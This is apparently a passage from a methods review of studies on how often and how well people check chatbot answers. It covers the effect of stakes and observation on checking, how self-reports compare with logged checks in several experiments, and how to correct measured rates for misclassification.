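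Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids much of this problem. If both groups face the same questions, bonus and error rate, these should shift both checking rates about equally, so the difference between the groups can still be right. An experiment such as the one by Villavicencio and colleagues, who varied how the system displayed its uncertainty, can therefore be informative even if its overall checking rate is unrealistic. However, the measure has to mean the same thing in every group. Ma and colleagues assigned students at random and found a real difference in source clicks, but it mostly reflects which tools the students had.

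Yazan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving participants either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and friendly phrases. They found no significant effect on checking, but their estimate was very imprecise. The odds of opening a non-AI page with the warm chatbot could plausibly have been anywhere from a tenth to three times the odds with the neutral one. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasise that the effect on agreement was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same size. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

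A more serious objection is that the difference between two groups may itself depend on the stakes. Suppose a new search button cuts the time for a check from 60 seconds to ten, and that people check whenever the expected gain is worth more than the time:

| Situation | What a check is worth | Checks without the button (60 seconds) | Checks with the button (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial question at home | 3 seconds | No | No |
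| Laboratory task | 14 seconds | No | Yes |
| Important question at home | 5 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The button raises checking from 0% to 100% in the laboratory but has no effect at home, where people would check the important answer and not the trivial one with or without it. Real people differ in how they value their time and how likely they think an error is, so the effects would be less extreme. But random assignment doesn't prevent the mistake of assuming the laboratory effect would also occur at home, since the laboratory result is correct for a check worth 14 seconds.

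In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rejection of wrong chatbot answers more than doubled with bonuses and feedback, but the effect of a wrong answer on accuracy changed fairly little. Without bonuses and feedback, participants solved 68.5% of the problems when the right answer was available from the chatbot and 30.7% when the wrong one was, a gap of 38 points. With bonuses and feedback, the figures were 81.0% and 45.5%, a gap of 36 points. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the gap fell from about 50 points to 44.

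This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and it tested how wrong answers affect accuracy, not how a button or a warning affects checking. The stakes were also low in both groups, since $0.20 with a lottery ticket matters much less than a missed flight or a wrong dose.

Researchers can test the objection by randomising the stakes along with the feature they want to study. They could offer some participants £0.10 for a right answer and others £5, give half of each group the search button, and see whether the button's effect differs between the two payments. This takes far more people than measuring the effect once. If 200 participants were split into four equal groups and about half of them checked, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about ±28 percentage points. Asking each person more questions would help only a little if most people check either everything or nothing,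 as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

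## How being observed changes checking

Most laboratory studies of checking record their participants, and being recorded may change how much people check. Researchers call this reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by measuring, watching or questioning someone.

Suppose a historian uses a chatbot while a researcher watches her screen over a video call. She opens a source she would usually skip, because she knows he can see her. He has asked her to think aloud, and voicing a vague doubt about a date makes her take it seriously enough to look it up. Then he asks why she trusts a casualty figure. She has no good reason, so she looks up the next figure before he can ask again.

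The recording shows three checks, none of which she would have made alone. She made the first because she knew someone was watching, the second because she had to talk, and the third because she was asked about checking. Removing one of these influences can leave the others in place. For example, participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues worked without an interviewer but could see the browser extension that recorded their visits.

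### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud. The best-known theory of when people can do this without changing how they think comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which divides spoken reports into three levels according to what the speaker has to do before speaking.

- **Level 1:** She says something that is already in her mind as words, such as the steps of a sum.
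- **Level 2:** She puts into words something she is already thinking about in another form, such as a mental picture of a chart.
- **Level 3:** She has to select particular thoughts or produce new ones, such as a reason for what she just did.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that speaking would change a person's thinking only if the instructions called for information she would not otherwise have attended to. Levels 1 and 2 should therefore not change her thinking, although Level 2 may slow her down. Level 3 can change what she does next.

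"Why do you trust this?" is a Level 3 question. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about a museum's opening hours may accept it without having a reason in mind. To reply, she has to look for a reason, and she may notice that the answer has no source. The question may therefore have prompted the evaluation that the researcher wanted to record. Her explanation may also be wrong. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Nisbett and Wilson in which people explaining their own behaviour afterwards identified its causes no better than observers did.

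Studies of AI answers often ask for such explanations anyway. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT*, for example, 27 people thought aloud while searching for health information in 2024, and the researchers could ask them to justify what they did.

### Effects on accuracy and time

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. According to *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013), 47 of the studies tested plain thinking aloud and 27 tested speech that included explanations.

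Plain thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. If half of all participants solved a problem, a correlation of this size would mean that about 48.5% of those who thought aloud solved it, compared with 51.5% of those who didn't. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

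These results support the theory, but they measure performance, not checking. A person could open twice as many sources and still get the same number of answers right. The extra time can also distort a count of checks. Suppose thinking aloud raises the time someone spends on each AI answer from three minutes to four. In half an hour, she gets through seven or eight answers instead of ten. If she checks one in five either way, she makes fewer checks even though her checking rate is the same.

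Thinking aloud may be more disruptive when people are busy. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes and interrupted them during some of the tasks. The half who thought aloud took longer to respond to interruptions, and the effect of thinking aloud on how many codes people solved depended on the type of interruption. Many people use chatbots between emails and phone calls, so results from quiet, single tasks may not apply to them.

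### A test in web search

The test closest to checking AI answers used ordinary web search. In *The role of thinking-aloud instructions and prior domain knowledge in information processing*, Kammerer and Gerjets (2013) gave 44 German undergraduates 20 minutes to compare low-carb and low-fat diets for a fictitious friend. The students could open 30 websites from three pages of search results.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group worked in silence, another had to say everything that came to mind, and the third had to mention the criteria they used to select results and assess web pages, which is a Level 3 request. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked.

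| | Asked for criteria | Only thought aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average remarks about information quality | 12.1 | 4.7 | – |
| Average remarks about the structure of pages | 5.5 | 1.1 | – |
| How closely viewing followed the order of results (100% = exactly) | 62% | 68% | 81% |
| Websites opened | 47% | 53% | 42% |

Students who had to give criteria made about two and a half times as many remarks about information quality. They may have evaluated the pages more carefully, or they may only have said more of what they were thinking. The eye-tracking data are better evidence that behaviour changed. Students who gave criteria jumped around the results more than silent students, who mostly read from top to bottom.

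Students who only thought aloud also followed the order less closely than the silent group, by 13 points. This difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08). Kammerer and Gerjets treat it as marginal, but with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out an effect of just thinking aloud.

The groups did not differ overall in the number of websites they opened, the measure closest to checking. Students who knew a lot about nutrition opened the most websites when they had to give criteria, while those who knew little opened the most when they only had to think aloud, perhaps because they felt overwhelmed and clicked on almost everything. If the same is true of checking AI answers, researchers can't correct for the effect of thinking aloud by subtracting a fixed number of checks from each person's total.

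### Academics with their own tasks

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) tried to observe people checking AI answers in more natural conditions. They watched 16 academic researchers, from PhD students to postdocs, use AI for 30 minutes each. The participants chose their own tools and worked on tasks they had already planned to do with AI, such as finding or summarising papers.

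This avoids several problems with laboratory tasks. Mistakes mattered, because an invented reference could end up in a participant's thesis. Nobody had planted errors in the answers. The consent process described a study of "information-seeking practices with LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots) and didn't mention verification, which the researchers told participants about afterwards.

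The choice of tasks was less natural. Participants proposed two or three in advance, and the researchers accepted only those that offered some chance to verify the AI's answers. They excluded programming, translation and creative writing. This makes sense in a study of how people verify facts, but it would exaggerate how often academics check AI answers in general.

An observer was still present while participants shared their screens over Zoom, thought aloud, and answered "opportunistic questions" about what they were doing and why. Asking someone why they had accepted a reference could reveal the real subject of the study, regardless of what the consent form said. Academics may also want to look rigorous in front of another academic. Nobody did the same tasks unobserved, so we can't tell from the study how much any of this affected their checking.

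Some features of the study could have hidden checks instead of adding them. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, and the recording ended before then. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that for new researchers this moment "may never come". They also concede that they couldn't see most quick decisions not to check. If a participant read a sentence and moved on without comment, the observer couldn't tell whether she had judged it plausible or never thought about checking it.

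The study is therefore better evidence of how academics check AI answers than of how often they do. Its examples of people not checking are particularly useful. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had named the wrong version of a model, GPT-4 instead of GPT-4V, and said it didn't matter. Another confirmed that one quotation was genuine but didn't check the next two. If observation mostly encourages people to check, these participants would probably also have skipped these checks at their own desks. It is harder to say whether they would have made the checks the researchers saw.

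### Thirty people using Bing-Chat

Participants had less freedom in *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026), a study from the Technion in Israel. The researchers observed 30 adults over Zoom in the summer of 2023. Participants first had to advise a friend who was thinking of buying an expensive detox kit, then did a second task on a topic they chose from a list of ten. They used both Google and Bing-Chat, an early version of Microsoft's Copilot.

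In a study by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues, half of the 30 participants clicked Bing-Chat's sources at some point to see whether they supported its answers. With Google, all 30 consulted at least three sources. The researchers accept that the research setting may have encouraged this cross-checking and probably made participants try harder in general.

The task itself may have encouraged checking. For each topic, participants had to give a recommendation and a brief justification three times: before searching, after using one tool, and after using the other. By the second topic, they knew they would have to justify their recommendations.

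But people didn't do everything that might have impressed the researchers. In an introductory meeting, the researchers had shown them how to question the chatbot about its evidence and sources, but none of them did so during the tasks. In the interviews afterwards, 26 people said that an author's expertise was important when they used Google, although only four had paid attention to the author while being observed. Of the 26 people who either checked Bing-Chat's answers against its sources or talked about doing so, 15 clicked the sources and 11 only talked about it. People can call a practice important without claiming to have done it, but the difference suggests that being observed doesn't make people behave as carefully as they think they should.

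### Why company can reduce checking

In eight experiments, Jun, Meng and Johar (2017, *Perceived social presence reduces fact-checking*) found that people judging ambiguous claims, such as news statements, were less likely to fact-check them when they felt that others were present than when they felt alone. Participants could earn money for their work.

One possible reason is that people leave the checking to somebody else. Suppose a check would cost someone £1 of her time and save her £2 on average. If she is alone, she should make it. But if she believes there is an 80% chance that another person will catch any mistake, her own check matters in only 20% of cases and is worth 40p. People might also be reluctant to question a claim in front of others, or feel less need to be on guard in a crowd. The last explanation fits Jun and colleagues' finding that people fact-checked more in social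 settings when they were made more vigilant immediately before judging the claims. That doesn't rule out the other explanations, since a more vigilant person may also be less willing to rely on others.

A researcher on a video call differs from the other people in the experiments because he isn't sharing the work. The participant can't expect him to catch mistakes for her, and she may think he is judging how careful she is. The experiments therefore show only that the presence of other people doesn't always increase checking, not that an observer reduces it.

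In some studies, participants could be both observed by a researcher and surrounded by other participants. If 30 students use a chatbot in the same computer room while software records their screens, each may want to look careful to the researcher but also assume that someone else will spot an error, so the net effect is hard to predict. These experiments also used claims like those on social media, and people may react differently to a private answer from a chatbot.

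Observation can also lead people to check answers where they aren't being recorded. Someone who wants to confirm an answer about an embarrassing illness may use her phone instead of a browser that she knows is recording her. The log then contains fewer checks even though she checks as much as before.

### When a question prompts a check

Asking people about a behaviour can change how they behave afterwards, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. This matters for studies that ask about sources after every answer, as Villavicencio and colleagues did, because after the first question participants know that another is coming.

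Suppose that people would check 20% of AI answers if nobody asked, and that being asked raises the rate to 30% on every later answer. In a task with ten answers, the first is unaffected and the other nine are not:

(20% + 9 × 30%) / 10 = 29%

If participants report all of their checks accurately, the reported and logged rates will both be 29%, and the gap will be zero. Both rates will still be nine points higher than the rate at which people check when nobody asks. A study can therefore measure the gap correctly during the task and still overestimate ordinary checking.

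The effect could also go the other way. If saying "yes, I checked" leads to several more questions about which sources they used, some participants may learn to say "no", or stop checking, to finish sooner.

Some evidence suggests that a question can change how people judge information. In *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) showed 3,157 Americans news about politics and COVID-19. People were worse at telling true from false when they also considered whether they would share the news. The study asked about sharing and measured judgement rather than checking, so we can't infer from it how much asking "Did you check?" would change whether people check the next answer. But it is a reason not to assume that an extra question is harmless.

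### Measuring the observer's effect

Researchers can measure reactivity by varying how they observe people and keeping everything else the same. Several designs do this, though each deals with only part of the problem.

| Design | What it can reveal or reduce | Use in studies of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Some people think aloud and others work in silence | Effect of talking | No known example |
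| Everyone's actions are in the log, but only half get questions after each answer | Effect of being asked | No known example |
| Recording lasts for weeks, and researchers discard the early days | Any effect of being watched that wears off | Long recordings exist, but no known test of whether the effect wears off |
| The consent form doesn't name checking as the subject | Reduces the effect of knowing what the study is about | Visani Scozzi and colleagues |

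Comparing people who think aloud with a silent group shows how talking affects checking, but not how being watched does. Both groups know that the researchers are recording them, which could raise checking equally in both.

The second design needs random assignment. Villavicencio's experiment asked about sources and Yazan's didn't, but comparing their rates would be a mistake because the questions, chatbots and pay also differed. With random assignment, any difference in logged checks between people who are asked about sources and people who aren't would estimate the question-behaviour effect. The two groups should check the first answer at about the same rate if nobody knows that questions are coming, so that answer can be used to test the random assignment.

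Long recordings rely on people getting used to them. Suppose that someone checks 40%, 32%, 26% and 22% of answers on the first four days, and then 20% a day for the next ten. If she receives the same number of answers every day, the average over all 14 days is about 23%, and discarding the first four gives 20%. But if she would check only 15% without the recording, discarding more days won't remove the remaining five points. Her rate could also fall because she has learned to trust the chatbot, so a fall doesn't prove that she has forgotten about the recording.

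Leaving checking out of the consent form doesn't show whether mentioning it would change how much people check. To find out, researchers could tell half of the participants that the study is about "how people look for information" and the other half that it is about "how people verify AI answers", then compare how much each group checks. Participants would need a full explanation afterwards. Those in the study of academics received one, and none expressed concern.

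Any of these comparisons would need far more people than think-aloud studies usually have. A study would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who check. With two groups of 15, and about half of the people checking, the margin of error on the difference would be about 36 percentage points.

Researchers could also collect records that already exist. When Schulz van Endert and Mohr compared people's estimates with the data stored on their phones, most of the recorded use came from before the session, so the study couldn't have influenced it. To study checking, researchers could ask people to share their chatbot and browser histories from the previous month. People who rarely check might be more likely to refuse, but those who agreed would have checked or not checked before anyone was watching.

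## Studies that compare reports with records for the same people

Well before chatbots existed, researchers compared what people said about checking information with what they did. In *The Role of Site Features, User Attributes, and Information Verification Behaviors*, Flanagin and Metzger (2007) studied how 574 people judged four kinds of website. People who reported more verification tended to do less of it under observation. This negative correlation doesn't show that they exaggerated, because it doesn't measure how much people over-report.

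The University of California, Santa Barbara, where both researchers worked, instead made a claim about the amount of checking. According to its news article, people generally reported verifying web information, but observation "suggested that this is not the case". The size of the implied gap depends on how much verification people claimed, and in other studies they claimed rather little. A later review, *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015), states that internet users report verifying information only "rarely" to "occasionally", mostly in ways that take little time and effort.

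Someone who truthfully says she verifies pages occasionally may not verify any during a short study. If she verifies one page in 20 and a study shows her four, there is an 81% chance that the researchers will see no verification. The type of page also matters, because people put more effort into verifying factual information than entertainment.

This could explain why observers see little checking, but not why the people who report the most checking do the least. Experienced users may have careful habits and report them, but recognise a reliable website at a glance and so make fewer visible checks. Others may overestimate how careful they are. Either way, the 2007 result suggests that self-reports can rank people in the wrong order, at least for websites.

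### Eight medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues collected both a report and a log for every answer, so the two can be compared directly. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, had used chatbots before and didn't work in medicine. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, a fungal infection of the groin.

Each question came with an answer that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. One of the four wrong answers was that Benadryl, an allergy drug, does not contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a steroid nasal spray.

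The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The baseline group saw only the answer. A second group also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on words with high model uncertainty.

The page listed sources under each answer and had a built-in Google search panel. In the question about sources, participants could tick the AI system's answer, the linked sources, their own internet search, or any combination of these as the basis for their final answer.

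The baseline group's results were:

| | Reported, AI right | Reported, AI wrong | Reported, average | Logged, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own internet search | 48.3% | 57.0% | 52.7% | 34.2% |
| Linked sources | 53.6% | 48.1% | 50.9% | 55.7% |

(The averages are simple arithmetic on the published percentages, with equal weight for right and wrong answers because there were four of each.)

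Participants reported searching for about 50% more answers than the log shows, a difference of 18 points. Reported searching exceeded logged searching under every display. The difference was about 14 points in the group with shaded words, 9 points in the group with scored reasoning steps, and at least 15 points in the group with a single score. For links, the baseline group's reports were slightly below the log.

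### Where the extra searches could come from

Some participants may have overstated how much they searched, since they were working for pay and ticking the search box takes less effort than searching. One person in the baseline group wrote at the end, "I independently verified each AI answer with my own research." Readers can't check that claim against the person's log because the published results don't pair comments with individual logs.

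Others may have searched somewhere else. The researchers ran the study online, so participants could have opened a new browser tab, and a log of what happened on the study page would probably miss it. If such searches explain the whole difference, people must have made them for

(52.7 − 34.2) / (100 − 34.2) ≈ 28%

of the answers without a logged search. That seems a lot when there was a search panel beside the question. It isn't impossible, because people may prefer their usual search engine, or may have asked another chatbot and called that an internet search.

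The wording of the question could also matter, since "based on" doesn't mean "opened". Someone who searched, found nothing useful and guessed would have no reason to tick the search box. Read literally, the wording should make reported searching lower than logged searching, but it was higher.

People could also have confused the boxes. A participant who opened a link to the Mayo Clinic's website and then looked around the site might reasonably call that her own search. This would move checks from the second row of the table (link use) to the first (searching), which fits the baseline group, where reported searching is too high and reported link use slightly low. It doesn't fit the group with shaded words, who reported more searching and more link use than the log shows, by about 14 and 8 points respectively.

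Some evidence suggests that people understood the question as asking what they agreed with. In the baseline group, participants ticked "AI system's answer" 78.7% of the time when the AI was right and 50.6% when it was wrong. Their own final answers matched the AI's 82.0% and 47.2% of the time, respectively. Participants were always shown the AI's answer, so if the box meant "I took this into account", they would have had little reason to tick it so much less often when the AI was wrong. Many seem to have ticked it when they agreed with the AI. If they treated the other boxes the same way, those ticks show which sources supported their conclusions rather than which ones they consulted.

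The published figures don't rule out any of these explanations. Asking "Did you search the web for this question, here or in another tab?" would have removed much of the doubt.

### Counting clicks on links

The logged figure for links in the baseline group may not be a share of answers, so its closeness to the reported figure (55.7% logged, 50.9% reported) may not mean that the reporting was accurate.

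Villavicencio and colleagues describe link clicking as a yes-or-no measure for each answer. Their detailed results, however, include a figure of 85.1% for wrong answers in one group, with a 95% confidence interval from 67.0% to 103.3%. No share of answers can be 103.3%. The interval is also too wide. Even if each of the 48 people treated all four wrong answers identically, so that the group supplied only 48 independent observations, the standard error would be about

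√(0.851 × 0.149 / 48) ≈ 0.051

That gives a margin of about 10 points either way, but the published margin is 18. The figure makes more sense as an average of 85 clicks per 100 answers, with some people opening several links under one answer and others opening none.

If the baseline group's 55.7% is also a count of clicks, the group's reports of opening links no longer match the records. For example, if people who opened any link under an answer opened 1.5 on average, 56 clicks per 100 answers would mean that they opened links for only about 37 answers. Their reports would then be 14 points too high, much like their reports of searching.

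The click figures also conflict with one another. For the group with scored reasoning steps, the overall rate is 31.8%. The text splits this into 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, but an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The detailed results give 20.2% and 36.6%, which could average to about 31.8%. The search figures for the same group are more consistent, at 15.7% and 33.9% in the text and 14.8% and 31.6% in the detailed results.

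One comparison is still valid despite these problems. In the group with scored reasoning steps, participants said they had based their conclusion on linked sources for 43.9% of the right answers. The highest figure for clicks on those answers is 20.2 per 100, so at most 20.2% of them can have had a click. For at least 24 answers in every 100, then, people reported using a linked source although the log shows no click. That is more than half of the answers for which they reported using one. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 12 points either way, but the difference is still clear.

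A search in another tab can't easily explain this, because the links were on the study page, though a log might miss a link that someone opened by right-clicking. Some participants may have claimed to read sources they hadn't opened. But the page listed sources by name, including Mayo Clinic and MedlinePlus, a US government health website, so a participant who trusted an answer because it cited them could sincerely say that her conclusion was based on the linked sources.

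This would also explain why, when the AI was wrong, clicks in this group rose from 20.2 to 36.6 per 100 answers but reported link use fell slightly, from 43.9% to 39.4%. People who doubted an answer may have opened its sources, found them irrelevant or broken (as some participants complained) and relied on something else, while people who believed an answer may have credited its sources without opening them.

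### How often the reports and the log could agree

Villavicencio and colleagues had a report and a log for each answer, but they published the two sets of rates separately and didn't say for how many answers the report and log agree. The rates give only a range for that number.

In the baseline group, people reported a search for about 53 of every 100 answers, while the log recorded one for about 34. The reports match the log for about 82 answers if people reported every logged search, but for only 13 if they reported none of them. The sensitivity of the reports, meaning the share of logged searches that people reported, could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

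Specificity has a tighter upper limit, of about 72%. People left the search box empty for only 47 answers in total, so they can have left it empty for at most 47 of the 66 answers without a logged search. If they ran some searches in other tabs, which the log would have missed, specificity would be higher when measured against a perfect record.

The researchers used both reports and logs, and took the logs as confirming the reports. That is reasonable for the direction of the main effect, since people who saw scored reasoning steps searched less than the baseline group by both measures. After the experiment, 12 people who saw scored steps explained why they hadn't verified anything, compared with five who saw a single score and four who saw shaded words.

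The size of the effect is less certain. Logged searching was 34.2% in the baseline group and 24.7% in the group with scored steps, a difference of 9.5 points. Reported searching differed by about 19 points. The diagram therefore appears to reduce searching about twice as much in the reports as in the log, although samples this small could produce part of that discrepancy by chance.

### From reports only to logs only

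Villavicencio and colleagues adapted many of their measures from an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, and added the log. Kim and colleagues studied how people react when a chatbot expresses uncertainty. Participants answered medical questions and could consult other sources, but the experiment relied on their own yes-or-no reports of whether they had done so.

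Yazan and colleagues considered this measure noisy. It also doesn't show how many pages a person opened or what kind. They couldn't tell from their own experiment how noisy the measure was, because they had no such reports to compare with their log.

Kim and colleagues found that people with access to AI fact-checked less than people without it, and noise in self-reports can shrink such a difference. Suppose self-reports have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% in both groups, and people actually check 20% of the time with AI and 40% without it. They will report checking 40% and 50% of the time, a difference of ten points instead of twenty. If the errors in the experiment were of this kind, AI reduced checking by more than people reported.

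But the errors may differ between the groups. A person without a chatbot can consult only outside sources, so she is unlikely to forget using them. A person with a chatbot may forget a brief search that only confirmed its answer. In that case, part of the reported difference would come from forgetting. The medical experiment with four displays gives some reason for caution. Equal errors in each group would have made the difference between groups smaller in the reports than in the log, but it was larger.

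The descriptions that Yazan and colleagues collected at the end of their experiment instead understated checking, since many people who had opened a non-AI page on every question didn't say that they always checked. A box marked "your own Internet search" reminds people of something they might have done, while an open question requires them to think of it themselves, so the question format may affect whether people seem to overstate or understate their checking.

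### Intending to verify and opening a panel

Some studies ask people what they would do with an answer instead of what they did. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of chatbot conversations, one about a travel or service decision and the other about poor sleep and daytime tiredness.

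Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw two additions below the answer. One was a row of source labels, such as "authoritative source A". The other was a short message that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check authoritative sources or consult a professional where appropriate.

Participants then used a 1 to 7 scale to rate three statements about cross-checking the information elsewhere, preferring authoritative sources, and asking a professional or an experienced person before acting. A small element below the questions was marked "source information (expandable)", and the survey recorded whether participants opened it.

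| | Plain screenshots | With labels and message |
|---|---|---|
| Average intention to verify (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Opened the source panel at least once | 27% | 42% |

Both measures were higher with the additions. The increase in intention was small but statistically clear. The odds of opening the panel were 1.76 times as high after adjustment for differences between the groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.27, so the additions may have had no effect on opening it.

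The figures don't show that people meant to verify the advice but mostly didn't, even though at least 58% of each group never opened the panel. The average intention rating of 4.41 is only a little above the middle of the scale. Someone who intends to ask a doctor doesn't need to open a panel in a survey, and nobody had a reason to check yet because nobody was about to act on the advice. The table compares group averages, so it also doesn't show whether the people with the strongest intentions were the ones who opened the panel.

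Yu and colleagues treat opening the panel as a sign of curiosity about sources, not as evidence of verification such as comparing websites or consulting a clinician. Even as a sign of curiosity, it is imperfect because participants were given cues to open it. The source labels came with a note saying that source information could be expanded, which gave people who saw them a hint to look for something to open. Participants in both groups had also just answered three questions about verifying, which may have prompted some of them to open the panel.

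### Checking often and checking well

A person can report her checking accurately and still be bad at it. *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* (Liu, Zhang and Pan, 2026) is closer to a study of how well people check. In May and June 2026, 1,206 mechanical engineering students at three Chinese universities completed an online survey and several tests.

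The students rated their own skill with AI on 20 questions. They also reported how often they checked its answers in eight ways, such as recalculating key results and looking up technical standards. The average was 2.70 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (almost every time). They then took a multiple-choice test with 12 scenarios. In one, they had to notice that an AI analysis had treated a beam fixed at one end as if it rested freely on supports.

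Finally, the students looked for faults in two AI solutions. One applied a bending formula to a twisted shaft. The other recommended an aluminium alloy for a welded bracket by the sea, based only on the alloy's strength. Two raters marked the replies independently, and the students averaged 6.06 out of 12.

| | Correlation with scenario test | Correlation with finding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated skill with AI | 0.265 | 0.095 |
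| Reported frequency of checking | 0.398 | 0.493 |

Students' opinions of their own skill accounted for about 1% of the variation in how well they scored on dealing with the faulty solutions, compared with about 24% for how often they said they checked. After allowing for the scenario test, year of study, AI use and a few other differences, students who were one point higher on the frequency scale scored about 1.9 points higher on the two tasks.

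This result is more encouraging for self-reports than the 2007 study of websites. Students' answers about specific acts seem to reflect what they do to some extent, even if they don't remember exactly how often they do it. But the correlation doesn't show that the reports are accurate, because Liu and colleagues had no records of whether students checked anything in their ordinary work.

The tasks also helped to create the relationship. Students were told to identify an error, so they knew there was one, and the test couldn't show whether they would have looked unprompted. Up to four of the 12 points were for naming suitable evidence or tools for a check, which a student can do if she knows how engineers check a calculation, even if she never does it at home. Good engineers may also check more and find more faults even if the checking isn't what helps them find the faults. Liu and colleagues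 found that their data also fitted the reverse order, in which performance predicts checking. Nobody supervised the tests, so some students may have used AI despite instructions not to.

Two invented students illustrate the difference between how often people check and how well they check. Each receives 100 AI answers, ten of them wrong, and checks 50, including five of the wrong ones. The first student recalculates the results and finds four of the five errors. The second rereads the answers and finds one. If both say they check half of their answers, a perfect log would show no gap between report and record, even though the first student accepts six wrong answers and the second accepts nine.

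Liu and colleagues suspected that confident students might check less well because they could be looking for confirmation instead of mistakes. Checking frequency did predict performance slightly less strongly among students who rated their skill highly. For them, one extra point of frequency went with 1.7 more points on the tasks, compared with 2.2 more for students who rated their skill low. But this difference explained only about 0.2% of the variation in scores, less than the study could reliably detect, and the researchers don't want teachers to discourage confidence because of it.

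The medical experiment is better evidence that checking can fail. When the AI was wrong, people in the baseline group reported basing 57.0% of their answers on their own internet searches, yet only 52.8% of their final answers were right, barely better than guessing. Some of those searches may not have happened, but the ones that did can't have helped much. The questions were deliberately hard, and people might do better on topics they know. To separate how often people check from how well they check, a study would need to record which evidence they consulted, whether it contradicted the AI's answer, and whether they changed their minds.

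### The comparisons side by side

The units and records differ too much to average these results.

| Study | Design | Unit | Report | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and Metzger | 574 people judging four kinds of website | Person | Self-reported verification | Observed verification | Negative relationship |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, searches | Experiment with eight medical questions, baseline group | Answer | "Your own Internet search" ticked | Searches in the log | 52.7% reported, 34.2% logged |
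| Same experiment, links | Same | Answer, though the log may count clicks | "Linked sources" ticked | Link clicks in the log | 50.9% reported, 55.7% logged |
| Yazan and colleagues | Experiment with six factual questions | Person | Description at the end | Pages recorded by a browser extension | 33 said they always checked, 82 opened a non-AI page every time |
| Yu and colleagues | Experiment with screenshots, adults aged 60 or over | Person | Intention to verify, 1–7 | Opening a source panel | 4.41 and 27% with plain screenshots, 4.72 and 42% with labels and message |
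| Liu and colleagues | Survey and tests of 1,206 engineering students | Person | Frequency of checking, 1–5 | Score for finding faults, with no record of checking | Correlation of 0.493 |

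## How to correct a reported or logged rate

Suppose people say they checked 60% of the AI answers they received, while a log records checks for 20%. Both figures contain errors, so the 40-point difference may not all be exaggeration. A researcher who knows roughly how large the errors are can estimate the true rate from either figure.

### From the measured rate to the true one

Let *p* be the share of answers that people really checked and *r* the share that a survey or log records as checked. A measure with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* records *Se* × *p* real checks and wrongly adds (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) unchecked answers, so

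*r* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

The formula finds where the reported rate falls between the rate people would report if they checked no answers and the rate they would report if they checked all of them. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, those two rates are 95% and 30% for checking all and none, respectively. A reported rate of 60% is 30 points above the bottom of that 65-point range, so the true rate is 30/65, or about 46%.

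Here are three invented cases:

| | Survey | Survey with lower specificity | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Specificity | 70% | 60% | 98% |
| Corrected rate | 46% | 36% | 37.5% |

The correction reduces the 40-point gap to about nine points. If the survey's specificity were 61%, both measures would give 37.5% and the gap would disappear. The log's corrected rate depends more on the share of checks the log misses. The correction assumes that share is half, and if it were 60%, the log's corrected rate would rise from 37.5% to 47%.

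### When the correction breaks down

Suppose people say they checked 60% of the answers they did check, and also 60% of those they didn't. The reported rate will then be 60% whether they check everything or nothing, so it contains no information about how much they check. Sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 40%, and because these add up to 100%, the formula divides by zero.

The correction becomes unreliable well before that point. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends looking first at the formula's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, known as Youden's *J*. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. A reported rate of 60% based on 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. After correction, the margin is about 5 points if *J* is 0.65, but 30 points if *J* is 0.10, even if the researcher knows the sensitivity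 and specificity exactly.

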